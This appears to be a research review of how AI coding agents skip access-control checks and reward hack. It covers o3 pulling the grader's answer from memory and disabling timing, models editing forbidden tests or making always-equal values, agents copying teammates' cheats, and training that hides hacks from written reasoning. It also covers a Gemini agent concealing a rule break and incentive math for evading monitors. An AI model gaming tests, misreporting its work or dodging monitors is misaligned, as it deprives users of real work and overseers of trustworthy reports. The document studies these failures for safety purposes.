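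These scores depend heavily on the tasks. In Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*, GPT-5.5 passed 68% of the security tests, three times its score in Endor Labs' tests. The trend is similar, though, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored only two points higher than GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI calls it the company's strongest cybersecurity model yet. Veracode also sells security tools.

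None of these figures separates missing access checks from other flaws. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) come closer in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They audited a random sample of 200 live applications built almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, with AI writing at least 90% of both the changes and the lines of code. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and found at least one in 91% of the applications. Broken access control was among the most common kinds, and it exposed a large amount of customer information in one healthcare provider's application. If asked, a model would surely say that few customers would want this.

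Deng and colleagues attribute the flaws to defects in the agents' memory, objectives and knowledge, so on their account lack of knowledge is only one of the causes. Asking for a production-ready application and using a scaffold designed for security worked best of the remedies they tried, but neither eliminated the flaws.

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (2026), Ong and Vikati had Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Codex (GPT-5.4) build the same web application. The request listed features such as logins, file uploads and administrator controls, but didn't specify security settings. The researchers then ran 33 exploit tests on the finished code. The overall scores mostly reflected the web framework the application used. If a framework supplies a protection automatically, a secure result doesn't show that the model reasoned about who should have access. A framework is less likely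 to supply an ownership check, because it has no information about whether a company's invoices are private.

An agent can fail to enforce a rule even when the rule is stated. In one *SecProbe* (2026) task, the agent had to serve files only to registered callers. The instructions explicitly required this check to be separate from the one that keeps requests inside the right folder. The agent kept requests inside the folder, but an unregistered guest could still fetch a file. This is a single illustrative case, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents make this mistake.

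### The same model as writer and reviewer

If a model leaves out a check because it doesn't know better, it should also miss the flaw when it reviews the code. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave five models 50 programming requests each, then had each model review its own flawed programs. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that develops the tool they used to find the flaws. The tool flagged 64.8% of the 250 programs and proved a flaw in 90 (36% of the total) by calculating an input that triggers it. The models recognized 70 of the 89 proven cases they reviewed (78.7%). Repairing every flaw they recognized would have reduced the share of programs with a proven flaw from 36% to 8%.

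The experiment probably exaggerates how much the models knew. Every program they reviewed was flawed, so a model that calls all code vulnerable would get a perfect score, and Mistral Large did identify all 17 of its own programs as vulnerable. Without reviews of sound programs, the experiment can't show whether a model recognized the flaws or would have called any code vulnerable. The flaws would also be wrong in any program, since most were arithmetic that produces a number too large for the memory reserved for it, and the models are now old.

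Telling the models in advance to follow good security practice reduced the share of flagged programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Telling them to be careful in general helped much less than asking them to examine particular code. Blain and Noiseux suggest that the models learned the unsafe pattern from the large amount of published code that contains it. That would also explain why the models did better in review, where they don't have to imitate such code.

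The written reasoning of newer models gives some further evidence. In *SecReason* (2026), 13.2% to 35.6% of working programs failed the security tests on one benchmark, and 42.6% to 61.3% failed on another. When the code was secure, the model's reasoning mentioned security in 12.5% to 78.6% of cases. Models therefore often write secure code without mentioning security, so its absence from the reasoning doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge. *SecReason* also gives an example of a model that reviewed its own draft and still missed the flaw, and proposes warning models of the specific flaw while they are still writing.

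For access control, the comparison is incomplete. Claude Code and Codex flagged over 90% of known faulty routes when Yang and colleagues pointed them at each one, but the tools had not written that code. A proper test would ask a model to build the invoicing application with a prompt that doesn't mention privacy, then show the code to a fresh copy of the same model and ask who can read whose invoices and whether they should be able to. It would also need to include correct routes to measure false alarms.

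### When the score and the task conflict

Reward hacking is harder to explain as an oversight than a missing check is, because the model has to do extra work to get around the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a calculation. The program o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that answer. The program also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to be almost infinitely fast.

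When METR asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted, so it doesn't answer "no" regardless of the task.

The model hacked in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, in about 30% on another, and in every run on one particular task. In the second set, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made a shortcut easier to find and may have drawn its attention to the possibility. METR knew of only one case of a human tester cheating in the same way, although testers earned more for higher scores.

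METR then added instructions to a different task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the result to fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

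With 20 runs each, the differences between the rows could easily be chance, but the instructions clearly didn't stop the behavior. In the second row, the instruction raised the question of the user's intention before o3 made its plan. This is evidence, at least for this second task, against explaining the 10 answers of "no" by saying that o3 considered the user's intention only once METR asked about it. METR suggests another possible explanation, that o3 treated the evaluation as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

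*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed much of the doubt about what counts as cheating by changing the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 2, a changed test might require 3. The instructions give the description priority over the tests, so a model can pass only by violating what the user asked for. The cheating rate is the share of tasks passed, and an ideal model scores 0%.

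The tests came in two versions. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer was wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the researchers kept the correct test and added a second one that required a different answer for the same input. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one-off tasks from real software projects and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained one-off problems.

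Part of the difference between 76% and 54% may come from real uncertainty about what was intended. In ordinary projects, a programmer who finds one test at odds with an old description might reasonably follow the test. That reasoning doesn't apply to the conflicting version, because nobody could want a function to return both 2 and 3 for the same input. But the conflicting version is also harder to pass, which would lower the rate even if intent made no difference.

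Some models got around the conflicting tests by editing them, which the instructions forbade. Others counted how often a function had run and gave a different answer the second time, or created a special value that would test as equal to anything.

Instructions had a large effect in some settings and a small one in others. On the conflicting tasks, the rates were as follows:

| Model and type of task | Loose instruction | Strict instruction | Strict, with the option to stop and call a person |
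|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% | – |
| o3, short problems | over 85% | 33% | – |
| GPT-5, real projects | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3, real projects | – | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, real projects | 55% | 50% | – |

The strict instruction told the model to look critically at the tests, stop if one was wrong, and not shape the code to pass it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% under this instruction, which shows that it could recognize the bad tests and avoid coding to pass them, but usually didn't unless told. One of the loose instructions demanded that the code pass all tests, which makes cheating look almost like obedience, but both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when Zhong and colleagues removed that demand.

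On real projects, the strict instruction barely reduced cheating, while the option to call a person reduced it a great deal for GPT-5 and o3. The models seem to have cheated partly because the scaffold made them try again after each failure. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It once said it was preserving "backward compatibility" when it made the code prefer an outdated setting, the opposite of what the task asked for. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. A second model, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation.

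### Newer models

Stronger models still reward hack. Rogero, who works for MIRI, an institute that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, collects the evidence from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its standard software tasks than any other public model it had tested on them. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

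Some of these numbers depend on a judgment about what users want. The company behind Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of real bugs, and concluded that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out. That defeats the purpose of a benchmark, but a developer with a broken program would often be glad to get the published fix.

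It is also unclear whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models generally hack more, though each has an exception for one company's models. In a third comparison, more capable models hack less.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

The most direct way to find out whether a model recognized the intended rule before breaking it is to read its reasoning. In excerpts that Rogero reprints, OpenAI models in training wrote things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a test. The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a model that identified an unambiguous rule in its instructions and reasoned that it could comply by refusing. It then broke the rule and considered how to hide this from the user. The Gemini case involved one agent in one unusual situation, so it shows that a model can recognize a rule and still break it, but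 not that this is common.

Training can change what a model writes in its reasoning without changing what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. No product came from the run. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

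If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the apparent improvement in the reasoning would then be a change in wording. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure probably caused the change.

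There are at least two possible explanations when a model takes a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning. The model may still recognize that the shortcut is unwanted but have learned not to write that, or it may have learned to take the shortcut without considering whether it is wanted. The measurements can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that reasoning that doesn't mention the shortcut is poor evidence of an honest misunderstanding, at least when training has put pressure on what the model writes.

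Reasoning that does mention the shortcut can mislead too. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of reward hacks came with an explicit rationale, and the rationales often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model could believe such a rationale or produce it because it leads to a high score.

### Permission and reminders from other agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to separating the explanations because its experiments change one thing at a time. They use faulty tests from ImpossibleBench. Every agent had the same written rule, which forbade code tailored to the tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task honestly. Most of the 20,111 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

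Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When agents could see a file in which a teammate's cheat carried the label "accepted", 94% of them cheated. In networks of 256 agents without such labels, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect of particular changes on GPT-5.6 Luna was:

| Change | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 6% | 44% |
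| A line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| A note beside an accepted cheat admitting that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |
| A teammate's warning about the test and the rule, beside a cheat with no label | 64% | 21% |

The first row is good evidence that an unclear setting causes some of the cheating. The sentence about acceptance doesn't cancel the rule, but an agent could take it as a sign of what the people running the system really care about. In their reasoning, agents often cited a teammate's acceptance as why they copied the cheat. The comparison isn't perfect, since the agents without the sentence also believed they were in a team.

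That explanation does not fully account for the second row. Agents who read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater had no good reason to think the cheat was allowed, yet 68% still copied it. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to pass the faulty test. Every honest solution fails it, but the teammate's code passes. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected code cheated anyway.

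The last row fits the idea that models often fail to apply a rule until they are reminded of it. The warning mostly repeated a rule already in the agents' instructions, though it also pointed out which test was wrong. With a second warning, cheating almost disappeared. In one set of teams, it fell from 61 of 80 agents with no warning to 12 with one and 2 with two. But once the record had labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

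Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a model can recognize the intended rule and follow it under the same pressure. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in another team's experiment, so the ranking of companies may depend on the setting.

### Disregard, inattention or ambiguity

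These experiments don't support a single explanation for every case. Inattention seems the most likely explanation for insecure code, because models recognize many of the flaws in their own code when they review it, and leaving out a check gains them nothing except a little less work. Some omissions may also be reasonable guesses, since a user who asks for a quick prototype might not want elaborate permissions.

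Cases of reward hacking vary more. GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on short problems after a clear instruction, which suggests it had been inattentive or unsure what the user wanted. That explanation fits o3's behavior in METR's tests less well. On one task, o3 kept planning to cheat after being told to use the intended methods, and on another it said its plan was not what the user intended. METR doesn't report both results for the same task, but together they suggest that o3 sometimes knew what the user intended and didn't do it.

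An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, supports this reading. According to Rogero, the researchers trained o3 to hold beliefs about what users and developers prefer and what the automatic grader prefers. When these preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favored the grader, and did so more as its training progressed. The researchers supplied the knowledge themselves, so a failure to infer what people wanted can't explain the result.

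A similar design would work for access control. Researchers could tell a coding agent that invoices are private and confirm, in a separate conversation, that it can list which of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's requests the rule forbids. They could then give the agent a test suite that passes only if Ben can read Ana's invoice. Varying the reminder and the apparent permission independently, as Vaid did, would show how much each affects whether the agent follows the rule.

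Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training might produce models that understand a rule and break it. Suppose an agent earns extra reward G by violating a rule, and a monitor notices the violation with probability p and imposes a penalty L. In the simplest case, violating the rule pays on average whenever

G > p × L

With G = 10, L = 30 and p = 0.25, the expected penalty is 7.5, less than the gain of 10, so training favors the violation. A better monitor with p = 0.5 raises the expected penalty to 15, and training then favors compliance. But if the agent learns to avoid notice and p falls to 0.2, training favors the violation again. Baum argues that such training teaches a model to treat a rule as an obstacle, when it should treat the rule as evidence of what people want, as the robot in inverse reward design does. Separate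 training in good behavior may not help if the model can tell the two kinds of training apart and follows the rules in only one of them. Baum is reasoning from incentives, not from measured behavior, and Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's tests suggests that the outcome isn't inevitable.

### Two uses of the same skill

Some failures happen because a model doesn't know what was intended. A system playing an old boat-racing game steered in endless circles to collect points because it had no concept of a race, and METR points out that such a system couldn't have known it was cheating. A model that understands why a company wants an ownership check will make fewer mistakes of that kind. It will also need fewer explicit instructions, and can tell a user when a written rule doesn't achieve what they want.

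A model can use the same understanding to see where a written rule falls short of its purpose. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make invoices private and checks the result with one test, in which Ben requests Ana's invoice and must be refused. An agent that doesn't understand the purpose might fail the test or pass it by accident, while one that does can see that the test covers only one of the eight forbidden requests and that refusing just that one would earn a perfect score. The agent needs the same insight to warn the developer that the test is too weak.

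Testers can make cheating less rewarding by keeping some tests secret. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on real projects fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks, which can be solved honestly. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. But if an access policy is unwritten, someone has to decide what Ben may see before anyone can write the hidden test.
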